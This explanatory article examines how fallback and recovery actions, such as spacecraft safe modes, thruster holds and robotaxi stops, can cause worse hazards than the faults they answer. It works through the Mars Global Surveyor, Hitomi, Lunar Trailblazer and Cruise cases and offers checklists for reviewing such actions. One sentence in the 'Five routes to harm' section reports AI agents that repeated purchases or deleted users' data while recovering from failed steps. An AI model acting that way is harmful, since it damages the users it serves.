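# Fallback and recovery actions that create worse hazards: how to choose, limit and test them

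## What contingency actions are and how they cause harm

A contingency action is anything a system does because its normal operation has failed or seems about to fail. For example, a spacecraft turns off its instruments and points its antenna at Earth, a chemical plant closes a feed valve, or a software agent resends a request that timed out. Engineers add such actions to keep a small failure from growing. Sometimes the action itself causes a larger failure, hours or months later, in a part of the system that was working. Anyone who designs a contingency action, or decides whether a system may use it, therefore has to consider the failure it could cause as well as the one it responds to.

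Some contingency actions are fallbacks, which move the system to a supposedly safer way of running or stop it. Others are recovery actions, which aim to restore normal operation by a restart, a retry, a rollback to an earlier version or a repair. The condition that starts either kind is its trigger. A successful fallback ends in a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without harm until someone or something restores it. Control engineers use a stricter related concept, the invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves under a given controller. For software agents, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes retrying, replanning, rolling back, issuing an offsetting action and handing the problem to someone else, each with its own preconditions and leftover risks.

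### Safe mode on a spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers have had to define these ideas explicitly because nobody can go and inspect the craft. *Fault Protection* (1995), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which manages many of NASA's planetary missions, summarizes practice on Voyager, Galileo, Magellan and Cassini. It defines "safing" as a general-purpose fault response that cancels non-critical command sequences and reconfigures the craft. The resulting state is called safe mode. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, lists the usual steps. The response shuts off all non-essential loads, turns the craft so that no part overheats or freezes, switches to a low-gain antenna, whose wide beam needs less exact pointing, and ends the running command sequence. Where the craft points depends on the mission. Cassini, which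 orbited Saturn, aimed its main antenna at the Sun, while Juno, at Jupiter, aims its antenna at Earth.

The craft then waits for instructions. JPL's rules call for a state that the craft can hold for at least two weeks while still able to receive commands, and they leave restarting a cancelled non-critical sequence to people on the ground. The trigger is usually a measurement that crosses a threshold. Many monitors act only after several such readings in a row, so that a passing glitch does not interrupt the mission.

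Cassini also had a recovery action for when no commands arrived. An onboard timer counted down from several days and restarted with every command from Earth. If it reached zero, the software treated the spacecraft as unable to receive commands, put it into safe mode and waited 15 hours so that controllers could try to get through. It then began switching radio units to their spares, pausing five to seven hours between steps. After nearly six days, it switched to the second computer and began the list again, repeating this cycle until a command arrived from Earth.

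Spacecraft enter safe mode fairly often. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) draws on a database of 240 safe-mode events on 21 interplanetary craft. Its fitted models assume that one event never leads to another, and give a mean of about 245 days between events and about 56 hours to recover. Safe mode can be triggered without a broken part. Morgan attributes two of Cassini's six safe-mode events up to 2010 to operator error, two to cosmic rays, one to a misaligned star sensor and one to an oversensitive setting in the attitude-control software.

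### Failed, costly and harmful fallbacks

Problems with fallbacks need different remedies, though people tend to lump them together. Some fallbacks do not work, so the original failure continues. JPL reports "numerous instances" of supposedly redundant systems that failed to switch to the backup path when the primary one stopped. Safe mode can also fail this way. Morgan points out in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that a total loss of power stops the main computer, and the safe-mode routine with it. JPL craft therefore carry a separate response that sheds non-essential loads as the voltage drops.

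Other fallbacks work but have side effects, which are changes that were not part of the action's purpose. On April 4, 2025, Juno entered safe mode twice during its 71st flyby of Jupiter, first about an hour before its closest approach and again 45 minutes after it. Each time it rebooted its computer, turned off non-essential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth, and its instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. NASA soon had high-rate contact again, and reported that Juno had recovered full capability after each of its four unplanned safe modes since 2016. The mission lost part of the science from that flyby, but this is hardly a reason to avoid safe mode.

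A fallback is harmful when, by doing what its designer intended, it creates a new hazard worse than the best alternative available at the time. For example, if a spacecraft enters safe mode while firing its engine to enter orbit around a planet, the response cancels the burn, and a healthy craft flies past the planet with no second chance. JPL's rules therefore reverse the usual priorities during critical events such as orbit insertion, and put finishing the event ahead of the craft's safety.

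Testing and better hardware can fix a fallback that fails to start. But if a fallback cancels an orbit-insertion burn, making it more reliable would only make the loss of the mission more certain, so the designer has to change what the fallback does or when it can run.

### Comparing an action with its alternatives

"Worse" needs something to compare with. The state before the fault will not do, because by the time the trigger fires no choice can bring it back at once. What matters is the set of courses still open at that moment, and one of them is to do nothing and let the fault run. Write E[L(a)] for the expected loss after action a: multiply each possible loss by its probability and add up the results. The excess harm of a is then

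E[L(a)] − min E[L(b)],

where b ranges over every available course, including a itself and doing nothing. An excess of zero means that no available course was better on average. A positive excess means that one was, however well the action dealt with the original fault. (Impact measures, which score how much an agent's action changes the world, also depend on a choice of comparison.)

A contingency action is easiest to judge when the alarm is false, because any hazard it creates has no offsetting benefit. JPL requires that a response triggered without a fault not endanger the spacecraft or the mission, though for critical events it relaxes this to a goal. When the fault is real, the judgment is harder because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk.

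Public policy researchers have studied this problem as "risk-risk trade-offs". *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collects case studies in which efforts to reduce health and environmental risks created new ones. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) calls the risk a measure is meant to reduce the "target risk" and the risk it increases the "countervailing risk". ("Iatrogenic" means caused by medical treatment.) Airbags are one of its examples. By 1997, according to US government figures, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children.

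Both kinds of airbag save lives on balance compared with having no airbag. The old passenger airbag looks much worse when compared with an airbag that adjusts to the occupant, combined with seating children in the back. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls options like this combination "risk-superior moves" because they reduce several risks together. The verdict on a safety measure can therefore change when someone thinks of another alternative, even without new facts about the measure itself. This is a practical reason to list the alternatives before arguing about probabilities.

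The comparison also keeps people from blaming a measure for harm that would have happened without it. Critics of asbestos removal and toxic-waste cleanup point to accidents among the workers. Wiener replies in a footnote that the countervailing risk is only the amount by which cleanup is more dangerous than the jobs these workers would otherwise have held. Likewise, damage that a fault would have done anyway is not harm caused by the fallback.

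Wiener's aim is to maximize the risk removed minus the risk added, and he rejects both "do no harm" and "ignore side effects" as rules. The effort of analysis also counts, so not every side effect deserves study. For an automatic fallback, nearly all of that analysis has to happen at the design stage. JPL puts a response on board only where controllers could not practicably act, or where the failure needs action within two weeks.

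A single bad outcome does not show that a decision was bad. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students the case of a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. If the figure of 70 applies to those who survive, surgery offers 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, compared with 10 without it. Although the students knew the odds, they rated the physician's decision to operate at 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, on a scale from −3 to 3. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. They rated the decision at 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure.

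Outcomes can help people judge a decision when they do not know what the decision-maker knew, or when similar decisions recur and the odds are uncertain. Baron and Hershey remark that someone who knows only that a space shuttle was lost may reasonably suspect a bad decision. An accident after a fallback is therefore a good reason to look for a consequence that the designer left out. But neither an accident nor a lucky escape proves whether the policy was wrong, which depends on what the designer could have known and on what else the system could have done.

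### Five routes to harm

Contingency actions cause harm in a few recurring ways, both on spacecraft and in software. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found AI agents that repeated purchases or deleted users' data while recovering from half-finished steps. One action can cause harm in several of these ways at once.

1. The action rests on a false picture of the state. Cosmic rays could make a power switch on Cassini register an excessive current that was not there, and in September 2007 one such false reading cut off a radio amplifier and led to hardware swaps and safe mode.

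2. It uses up or removes something that the system needs later, such as propellant, a spare unit or stored energy. When the Phoenix lander on Mars went into safe mode after a low-power fault in October 2008, it also shut down one of its two batteries, part of a wider response than controllers had expected, as Lakdawalla (2008) reported.

3. The destination is not safe for long. Two weeks in safe mode suited Cassini on its way to Saturn, but once there it needed three course corrections on each loop, and a slow recovery could have carried it off its planned path.

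4. Two responses collide. JPL's minimum design assumption is that a second fault never arrives before the response to the first has finished; when one does, a response that sheds power can turn off the heater that another has just turned on.

5. The action takes away the means of correction. If a response switches off the only working receiver, controllers cannot send the command that would reverse it, and JPL's rules accordingly insist that safe mode provide a command link in the long term.

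### A pump in a basement

In an invented example, a pump keeps a basement dry, and a backup generator stands in the same basement. A sensor on the pump's bearing sounds an alarm, and an automatic fallback stops the pump to save it from damage. Water begins to collect and reaches the generator after six hours. Losing the pump would cost 20 units, and losing the generator 200.

The bearing alarm is the trigger, and stopping the pump is the fallback. Restarting the pump or replacing the bearing would be a recovery action. Damage to the pump is the target risk, and damage to the generator is the countervailing risk. Stopping is a safe state for the pump with no time limit, but it is safe for the basement for only six hours. A designer who thinks only about the bearing will miss that limit, and the owner may not notice it until the generator fails to start in the next power cut.

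The fallback may still be the right choice, even though 200 is more than 20. The owner could let the pump run, stop it and call a mechanic, or stop it and start a portable pump. The best choice depends on how often the alarm is false, how long a worn bearing lasts, and whether anyone can get to the basement within six hours.

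## Listing what a fallback assumes and what it changes

A designer can find many harmful fallbacks by writing down what each one relies on and what it changes. The work is tedious, and several spacecraft teams have done only part of it. The investigations of three lost spacecraft, from 2006, 2016 and 2025, are detailed enough to work out which entries on such a list would have exposed the danger.

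### The list

For each fallback, the designer writes down:

1. Every sensor reading and stored value that the fallback uses, including those that decide whether it starts. For a stored value, the entry includes where the system keeps it, who last changed it and how they checked the change.
2. The equipment that has to work, such as a spare computer, a thruster or a charged battery.
3. What the fallback does to power, heat, attitude (the direction in which the craft points), fuel and communication. The entry covers the whole time the system may have to stay in the new state.
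4. Which response starts next if any of these changes sets off another trigger, and what happens if the same fallback runs again.

The designer also asks whether the fault that triggers the fallback could have compromised anything listed in the first two entries. For example, if a backup power line runs through the same cable duct as the main one, a single fire could damage both.

The quantities in the third entry suit a spacecraft. They might instead be pressure, temperature and liquid level for a chemical plant, or data, money and access rights for a software agent.

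The basement pump's fallback uses one reading, from the bearing sensor, and needs a relay that can cut the motor's power. It protects the bearing but lets water reach the generator after six hours. No other response follows, because nothing in the basement measures the water level. Listing these facts makes it easier to spot a cheap improvement, such as a float switch that alerts the owner or restarts the pump before the water reaches the generator.

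### Two established methods

Engineers have made similar lists for equipment for decades. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the consequences for the rest of the system. A typical worksheet has a column for whatever compensates for the failure. Analysts tend to enter fallbacks there, as the remedy, and analyze them no further. To examine the fallback itself, the analyst has to give it its own rows, for cases such as a false start or an outdated stored value.

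FMEA is less suited to harm that can occur without any part failing. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the analyst looks for "unsafe control actions". For each command a controller can give, the analyst identifies when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

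A command that stops charging a spacecraft's battery is a small fallback against overcharging. Omitting it when the battery is full can damage the battery. But giving it when the battery is hot for a reason other than overcharging leaves the spacecraft short of energy, and repeating it over many orbits can leave the spacecraft with none. This can happen even when the temperature sensor is accurate and the software follows its rule correctly, as it did on Mars Global Surveyor.

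### An attitude that overheated a battery

NASA lost contact with Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006, after ten years of operation. *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by a NASA internal review board, traces the probable cause to routine maintenance more than a year earlier. Each of the orbiter's two redundant control systems stored the angle at which the main antenna should point in contingency mode, the state the craft entered after a serious fault. In September 2005 controllers updated the two copies at different times and entered the angle with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but the team noticed it in a later memory readout and decided to remove it. In June 2006 they sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses.

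The misplaced data damaged two independent settings, disabling the limits on how far the solar arrays could turn and corrupting the antenna angle for contingency mode. The team noticed no trouble from either error for five months. Then, on November 2, a routine command moved the arrays away from the Sun to control the craft's temperature.

1. With no limits in force, one array ran against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software registered a stuck joint and put the craft into contingency mode.
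2. The contingency attitude exposed one of the two batteries to direct sunlight, and the battery overheated.
3. The power software treated the high temperature as a sign of overcharging, and cut charging short on every orbit that followed.
4. The other battery kept charging, but it could not carry the full electrical load alone. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours.
5. Because of the corrupted angle, the antenna pointed away from Earth although the craft itself had the right orientation for contact, so controllers could not see what was going wrong.

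The last routine contact gave the team little reason for alarm. The craft reported a stuck array drive and an automatic switch to the spare controller, but also that the array was now turning freely. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers on Earth detected no signal. During the following week, the team discovered that radio-science equipment had recorded a signal too weak for those receivers.

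The heat entry on the list would have helped most here. To fill it in, someone has to work out which parts of the craft face the Sun in the contingency attitude, and for how long. When NASA released the findings, it said the programmed safety response did not include making sure the orientation was thermally safe. The board planned to recommend evaluating other missions' contingency modes for overheating.

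The entry on sensor readings also matters, but only in combination with the entry on heat. Battery temperature is a usable sign of overcharging as long as nothing else heats the battery. A power systems specialist could find that rule sensible, and an attitude control specialist could find the contingency attitude sensible, but neither would see the problem unless the rule's assumption and the attitude's heating effect were listed on the same sheet.

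The list would have marked the antenna angle as a value that only a fallback uses, though it would not have stopped anyone from typing a wrong address. A wrong value in the everyday control software often causes visible trouble soon after the change, but one that the craft reads only in an emergency can stay in memory for months. Such values therefore need a deliberate check after every upload. The team had a way to do this, since a memory readout had revealed the original mismatch.

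Redundancy did not protect against this mistake, because a single upload both caused the false fault that started the fallback and corrupted the antenna angle that the fallback needed.

### Thruster settings that nobody had checked

Hitomi, an X-ray observatory of the Japanese space agency JAXA, broke apart in orbit on March 26, 2016, less than six weeks after its launch. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the events from telemetry, simulations and structural analysis. The failure began when the software calculated that the satellite was turning, although it was holding still.

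Hitomi worked out its attitude from gyroscopes, which measure how fast the satellite turns, and a star tracker, which measures where it points. Gyroscopes have a small steady error, or bias, that adds up over time. The software therefore kept comparing the two instruments to estimate the bias, and subtracted it. Write ω for the true rotation rate, b for the true bias and b′ for the estimate. The gyroscope reads ω + b, and the software takes the rotation rate to be ω + b − b′. A controller that holds this figure at zero leaves the satellite turning at

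ω = b′ − b.

With a good estimate that is almost nothing. On March 26 the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour.

The estimated bias stayed high because of a design choice that favored observing time. After each turn toward a new target, the software restarted its estimate with settings that made it settle quickly but also made the estimated bias spike briefly. Readings from the star tracker normally brought it down again. This time the tracker locked on to the stars at about 4:10 in the morning, Japanese time, and lost them almost at once, while the estimated bias was still high. By the time it resumed tracking, at about 4:14, the attitude it measured differed from the calculated one by more than one degree. (Four minutes at 21.7 degrees an hour comes to about 1.4 degrees.) The designers had set the software to reject star-tracker readings that far off as probable tracker errors, so from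 then on it rejected every correct reading.

Hitomi's reaction wheels, which turn the satellite by changing speed, now worked to cancel a rotation that did not exist, and so created a real one. The software checked the Sun's direction against its own attitude estimate, which was wrong. A sun sensor on board could have revealed the error, but the designers had not connected it to this check because it might have interrupted good observations. Its accurate field of view covered 20 degrees, while normal observations allowed the Sun to be up to 30 degrees off axis. Almost six hours later, the Sun was about 123 degrees from the axis that should have stayed within 30 degrees of it.

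Meanwhile the wheels were storing momentum. Magnetic devices should have removed it by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but they too depended on the attitude estimate. The last telemetry showed 112 newton-meter-seconds, against a limit of 120. When the total passed the limit, the satellite switched from the wheels to a safe hold that used thrusters.

The thruster settings had been wrong for almost a month. In late February, Hitomi had extended a long boom, which changed its balance, so the thrusters needed new control parameters. An operator at JAXA's support company copied figures by hand from one software tool into another, which required certain negative numbers to be entered as positive. The operator was doing this job for the first time, with tools that had no manual, and did not know to convert them. Someone then orally asked a colleague to run a simulation, but did not explain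 that the new settings needed verification. Nobody verified them, and JAXA did not check for verification before ordering the upload on February 28.

With the wrong signs, a request to slow the rotation could fire the thrusters that sped it up. According to JAXA's structural analysis, Hitomi's boom fails at 90 to 125 degrees a second, depending on the axis, and the bases of its solar arrays fail at 150. Hitomi was turning at about 0.006 degrees a second when the safe hold began, so the safe hold had to increase the rotation by a factor of more than ten thousand to reach even the lowest of those speeds. The boom and both arrays came off, probably within 40 minutes.

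The table fills in the list for this safe hold.

| Entry | Hitomi's thruster safe hold | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Gyroscopes and sun sensor, after a switch to the spare units | Does the trigger use the sun sensor as well? (It did not.) |
| Stored values | Mass properties and thruster control parameters | Who has verified them since the boom extended? (Nobody.) |
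| Equipment | Spare control computer, spare thrusters, propellant | Do the spares depend on the same stored values? |
| Power | Turns the arrays toward the Sun; waits if the satellite is in shadow | How much charge is left after hours of poor pointing? |
| Heat | Rotates the satellite about each axis in turn to find the Sun | How much sunlight can the instruments take? (The design limited the search for this reason.) |
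| Attitude | Damps rotation above 0.08 degrees a second, finds the Sun, then spins at 0.25 degrees a second | What stops the firing if the rotation gets faster? |
| Fuel | Uses propellant to damp the rotation and search; the slow spin keeps later use low | How many searches can the tank support? |
| Communication | Waits for recovery commands from the ground | When is the next contact? |
| Next response | None before the ground acts | Is there a gentler response that could run first? |

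Hitomi had a second, gentler safe hold that used the wheels. According to JAXA's analysis, if an independent sun-sensor check had started it, the satellite would have switched to its spare control computer and reset the bias estimate, the magnetic devices would have removed momentum from the wheels normally, and the thrusters would have stayed off. But when the trigger was too much momentum in the wheels, the design went straight on from the wheel-based safe hold to the thrusters. Compared with the wheel-based response, which was the best available alternative, the thruster response looks very poor.

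Almost none of this requires foreseeing the star tracker's lapse, though the tracker was already a known weakness. JAXA counted 19 earlier irregularities since launch and planned to adjust the settings after March 26. Whatever the original fault, the entry for stored values would have shown that those values had never passed a simulation. With correct values, the safe hold would probably have worked.

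### Responses that set each other off

NASA launched Lunar Trailblazer, a small, low-cost orbiter, on February 26, 2025 to map water on the Moon. Its signal disappeared the next day. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) attributes the failure to many wrong actions by the onboard fault protection, combined with an error in pointing the solar arrays. The board wrote, "Any single anomaly could have been recoverable given enough time."

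The first response came from the craft's over-voltage protection, which tripped at a harmless voltage four times during the failure because its threshold was too low.

Safe mode had its own error, a fixed value with the wrong sign that turned the solar arrays away from the Sun. This cut the power supply that safe mode is mainly meant to maintain. The engineers had defined the axes of the array joints as pointing out of the vehicle instead of into it, and had used the same wrong definition to calculate the target angles for launch.

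The over-voltage response should then have stopped the safe-mode command sequence before sending its own commands, but its abort command did not work with the flight software. Both sequences kept commanding the arrays, and the conflict caused the main computer to reboot. Another response, which handled errors on the link between the computer and the power unit, unnecessarily reset the power system.

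The ground team corrected the pointing error but did not save the correction in the memory that survives a reset, so each reset turned the arrays away from the Sun again. The number of resets eventually reached the maximum that the fault protection allowed.

When the power unit reset itself, it opened all its switches, and the radio software no longer matched the radio's actual state. For about four hours, controllers could see the craft's carrier signal and expected to be able to command it. They had prepared to turn the panels toward the Sun and to upload corrected files for safe mode and the voltage limits, but the misconfigured radio accepted neither commands nor files. The radio started correctly on its third start after a reset, but within five minutes the battery was too low to run it.

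An engineer who reviews these responses one at a time may find each of them reasonable apart from a wrong number or command. The fourth entry shows the problem more clearly because it traces how each response leads to the next. The over-voltage response conflicts with safe mode, which causes a reboot, and the reboot restores the wrong array angle. The battery then loses charge, and the over-voltage protection can trip again because its threshold is still wrong. A loop of responses needs either a way out or a limit on how often it can run. Lunar Trailblazer had a limit on reboots, but reaching it did not leave the craft in a state it could sustain.

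The board also criticized the structure of the fault protection. Two parallel authorities could put the craft into safe mode, where a single one should have had control. Part of the protection was in a commercial software package and part in command sequences that Lockheed Martin, the builder, had written, and Lockheed Martin had not examined what happened when the sequences ran at the same time. (Collisions between controllers can occur even when each has correct settings, and need an analysis of their own.)

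Some of these responses existed because engineers had used fault protection to cover a problem they did not understand. During assembly and testing, one data link produced many errors, and the craft behaved differently after every reset. Lockheed Martin treated the errors as faults for the onboard protection to handle. Using fault protection this way turns a rare emergency action into a frequent one. If a reset that is acceptable once a year may happen several times in one night, its effects on power, radio and memory need to be reviewed again.

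In this case, the list would have recorded the voltage threshold, the array angle, the permanent memory and the radio's state after a reset, and it would have made the loop visible. It could not have shown that the sign of the array angle was wrong. Finding that error required somebody to move the real arrays with the final software and look at them, which the team never did.

### A safe mode that was unsafe as designed

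NASA lost contact with Lewis, a small technology satellite, three days after launching it in August 1997, and correct numbers would not have prevented the loss. The satellite's safe mode pointed the solar arrays at the Sun and used thrusters to hold that attitude. It was supposed to do this for at least 72 hours without help. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) calls the design "technically flawed".

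A rigid body spins stably about the axis with the largest or smallest moment of inertia, but not about the one in between. Lewis's safe mode pointed the in-between axis at the Sun and relied on a single gyroscope that could not sense rotation about that axis. A slight imbalance between the thrusters was enough to start an undetected spin. As the spin spread to another axis, the thrusters fired more and more to counter it.

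As a second protective measure, meant to save fuel and prevent an accidental spin, the processor switched off the thrusters if they fired for more than 225 milliseconds in any 61.4-second period. It then shut down the main set, followed by the spare set, which left nothing to control the satellite. Lewis turned until its arrays were nearly edge-on to the Sun, and its battery ran down.

The engineers had simulated safe mode for about twice the required 72 hours and found it stable, but the simulation left out thruster imbalance. When investigators added it, the simulated satellite lost control in much the same way as the real one. A list of safe mode's assumptions would have included "no rotation about the Sun-facing axis", with no sensor to check it. The engineers of a commercial spacecraft with a very similar control system had analyzed thruster imbalance and used more than one gyroscope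 in safe mode.

Confidence in the safe mode also made the failure harder to catch. The ground crew found Lewis out of control on August 25, with its battery partly discharged, and restored it to safe mode. They watched it for four hours and then, without knowing what had gone wrong, left it unattended for about 12 hours, during which the final spin began.

NASA's Mars orbiter MAVEN, like Lewis, was spinning in safe mode, but the published evidence does not show that safe mode caused its loss. MAVEN passed behind Mars on December 6, 2025 with all systems apparently normal, and the usual signal did not return. A recovered fragment of telemetry showed that it was in safe mode and rotating unusually fast. In June 2026 NASA announced that the rotation had drained the batteries and that the craft could not be recovered. The root cause was still under investigation, and the agency expected the review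 board's final report later in the year. Safe mode may have begun because of the rotation, or before it, or something else may have caused both.

### Keeping the list true

People on these projects already knew several of the important facts. During Hitomi's design, a review group confirmed that the bias estimate rose after a restart, and a later discussion concluded that the settings did not need changing, though not every member agreed. Engineers also discussed an automatic check for missing star-tracker updates and decided that ground controllers could watch for them, but nobody gave the controllers sufficient instructions. JAXA found that the project's documents did not make clear who was responsible for following up on such concerns.

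Something similar happened with Lunar Trailblazer. A power specialist corrected the over-voltage threshold and wrote the change down, but it never reached the final fault-protection documents or the software. During testing, someone recorded that the two arrays turned in opposite directions, and the team closed the item with a note that the software commands would allow for this.

Each assumption on the list needs a named person who is responsible for it and who compares it with what is actually in the system's memory, because the document can be correct while the value on board is wrong. If an entry relies on operators to watch for a problem, they need to know what to look for and what to do about it.

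The list also goes out of date. Hitomi's thruster settings became wrong when they were adapted to the extended boom. Engineers loaded a new safe-mode configuration onto Lunar Trailblazer just before it left for the launch site, when they could no longer move the arrays to test it. Mars Global Surveyor had been through ten years and several mission extensions, and NASA's board thought the team should have periodically reviewed whether the control parameters still suited the craft. It is sensible to review the affected entries again after any change in the hardware, the stored values or the mission phase, even if the fallback's code hasn't changed.

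All this takes time, and small projects have little of it. Lunar Trailblazer's team was large enough to deal with known problems but not to look for unknown ones, and a changing launch date added to the pressure. The failure persuaded NASA to put more effort into at least one similar project. Robert Lillis, who leads the Escapade mission to Mars, told Michigan Public (2026) that NASA gave the mission's two low-cost spacecraft extra scrutiny before their launch in November 2025.

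If a team cannot examine everything, it can start with the fallbacks that run without human approval and the values that nothing else uses. For the rest, the NASA board advises that if understanding a risk would cost too much or take too long, everyone involved should know that they are accepting a risk of unknown size. On the list, the team can write "unknown" in the entry, because a reviewer may take a blank to mean that the fallback has no effect there.

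## Choosing the state to fall back to

Once the designer has written down a fallback's assumptions and effects, they can judge the state it leaves the system in. The state's name is a poor guide to whether it is safe. The satellite Lewis lost control in its safe mode, and a stopped car or an idling refinery unit can be dangerous too. Control theory has a stricter test, which is a useful checklist even when nobody can do the full mathematics.

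### The formal test

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, define a valid fallback for self-driving cars in a way that suits other machines as well. Write x_k for the state of the system at step k, such as a car's position and speed. Let S be the set of states that break no safety constraint, and let M be the part of S that the fallback aims for. The fallback is valid if, for some finite number of steps K,

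x_k ∈ S for every k from 0 to K, and

x_k ∈ M for every k ≥ K.

The system reaches the set M in finite time without breaking any constraint, and then stays there. It can stay only if M is an invariant set, which means that for every state x in M, the controller has at least one permitted command u for which the next state, f(x, u), is also in M.

This definition does not require that the system can ever return to normal operation. A car that pulls onto the shoulder and then drains its battery satisfies it. For most fallbacks, the designer should add the condition that some action by the system or a person can return the system from M to normal operation without breaking a constraint. If no such action exists, the fallback takes the system out of service permanently. That can still be the best choice, but the loss is much greater.

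For the basement pump, the state is the water level, and S contains every level below the generator. While the pump is off and water flows in, no level is invariant, because the water reaches the generator after six hours. A float switch that restarts the pump can make S invariant if the pump still runs and removes water faster than it comes in.

### Keeping an escape open

A safe state is useless if the system can no longer reach it. Some planners for cars and drones deal with this by always keeping a verified escape trajectory, a complete sequence of commands that ends in an invariant set. At each step, the planner does the following:

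1. It picks the next ordinary move and computes a new escape from the state to which that move would lead.
2. It checks every step of the new escape against the constraints, for all the behavior of other road users that its model allows.
3. If the check succeeds in time, the vehicle makes the ordinary move and the planner stores the new escape. If it fails, the vehicle starts on the escape already in storage.

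The stored escape is still good in the second case because the planner already verified it from the state the vehicle is now in. After the vehicle carries out one step, the remaining steps are still valid, and the invariant set's own controller takes over when they end. So if the planner has a valid escape now, it will have one at every later step. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. The planner must have a valid escape at the start.

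Computing the largest possible invariant set would give the vehicle the most freedom, but Zheng and colleagues note that the exact calculation becomes impractical for vehicle models with about five dimensions or more. They describe a method by Pek and Althoff that instead verifies only that one trajectory to a safe state exists within a limited time. The planner may therefore reject a safe move because it failed to find such a trajectory.

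The pump example shows what happens without such a check. Suppose the owner needs two hours to fetch a portable pump and start it. If they look in every hour, they can still wait at the three-hour check, because there will still be time at four. At four hours they have to go, because at five it will be too late to save the generator, even though it will still be dry and look fine. Zheng and colleagues call the states from which every permitted command leads to failure the "inevitable failure set". A fallback that starts in one of these states cannot work, however good the state it is meant to reach.

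### Where the guarantee stops

The argument for recursive feasibility depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. A car traveling at 14 meters per second, about 50 kilometers per hour, and braking at 7 meters per second squared needs v²/2a = 14 meters to stop. On ice that allows only 1 meter per second squared, it needs 98 meters. A planner that assumes a dry road will keep verifying 14-meter escapes on the ice, and the error won't be apparent until the car has to use one.

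Many planners also assume that other drivers obey the traffic rules. When someone breaks them, Zheng and colleagues warn, "the fail-safe maneuver itself might provoke a collision". For example, a car that brakes for an obstacle may be hit by a driver following too closely. A planner that instead assumes the worst of everybody may find no safe move and leave the vehicle standing, which roboticists call the "frozen robot problem". No assumption avoids both problems, so a designer has to choose which behavior by others to guard against and record the choice with the fallback's other assumptions.

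Engineers have also used formal logic to prove that the software always switches to the right fallback when, for example, satellite positioning fails. Such a proof covers a simplified model with a few discrete states, so engineers still need to test separately whether a real car can follow the resulting trajectory in a high-speed emergency stop.

Making an escape depend on fewer things can make its guarantee more robust. Zheng and colleagues cite a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only the wheel-speed and steering-angle sensors. Jonasson and colleagues validated it in 2020 for a power blackout that cuts off all external positioning. When two escapes are of similar quality, it is sensible to prefer the one that needs fewer things to still be working.

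### Stopping as the default

The usual fallback for a road vehicle is to stop. The engineering body SAE International calls the fallback state a "minimal risk condition" in J3016, its standard vocabulary for driving automation. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this means a stable, stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk does not have to be the smallest available, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

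A stopped car can no longer run into anything, but it may still be in the way. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of such cases. In 2023, San Francisco's transportation agency complained of robotaxis that repeatedly stopped in travel lanes and blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several vehicles pulled over as their safety response prescribed, and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. Also in Austin, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders moved it. (Many vehicles stopping at once is a further problem.)

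These reports show that the harm is real, but not how common it is, because they leave out all the stops that prevented a crash or inconvenienced nobody. They also show that the usual argument for stopping is incomplete, because it covers only the risk to the car and whatever it might hit. The ambulance's delay affects somebody nowhere near the car, so designers will miss it unless they deliberately look for it.

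Stopping may not even be the best way to avoid the crash. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) ran 1,880 simulations of a car meeting a hazard at a T-junction, with varying speeds, warning times and road friction. Evasive steering avoided the collision in 81% of cases and reduced the mean impact speed to 9.0 kilometers an hour, from 18.9 with emergency braking alone. These results come from a single road layout and assume that the car's sensors and software can identify the hazards around it. Swerving depends on that assumption more than braking does, because it takes the car into space it would not otherwise have entered.

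### The Cruise collision

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless car in San Francisco stopped in a poor but tolerable state, then left it for one its software rated as better. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ran the car, commissioned an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman reconstructed the sequence of events from their reports.

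A human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, and the impact threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Her body made a wheel slip, the software detected that the car was not moving properly, and the car slowed to a halt 8.8 seconds after hitting her. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

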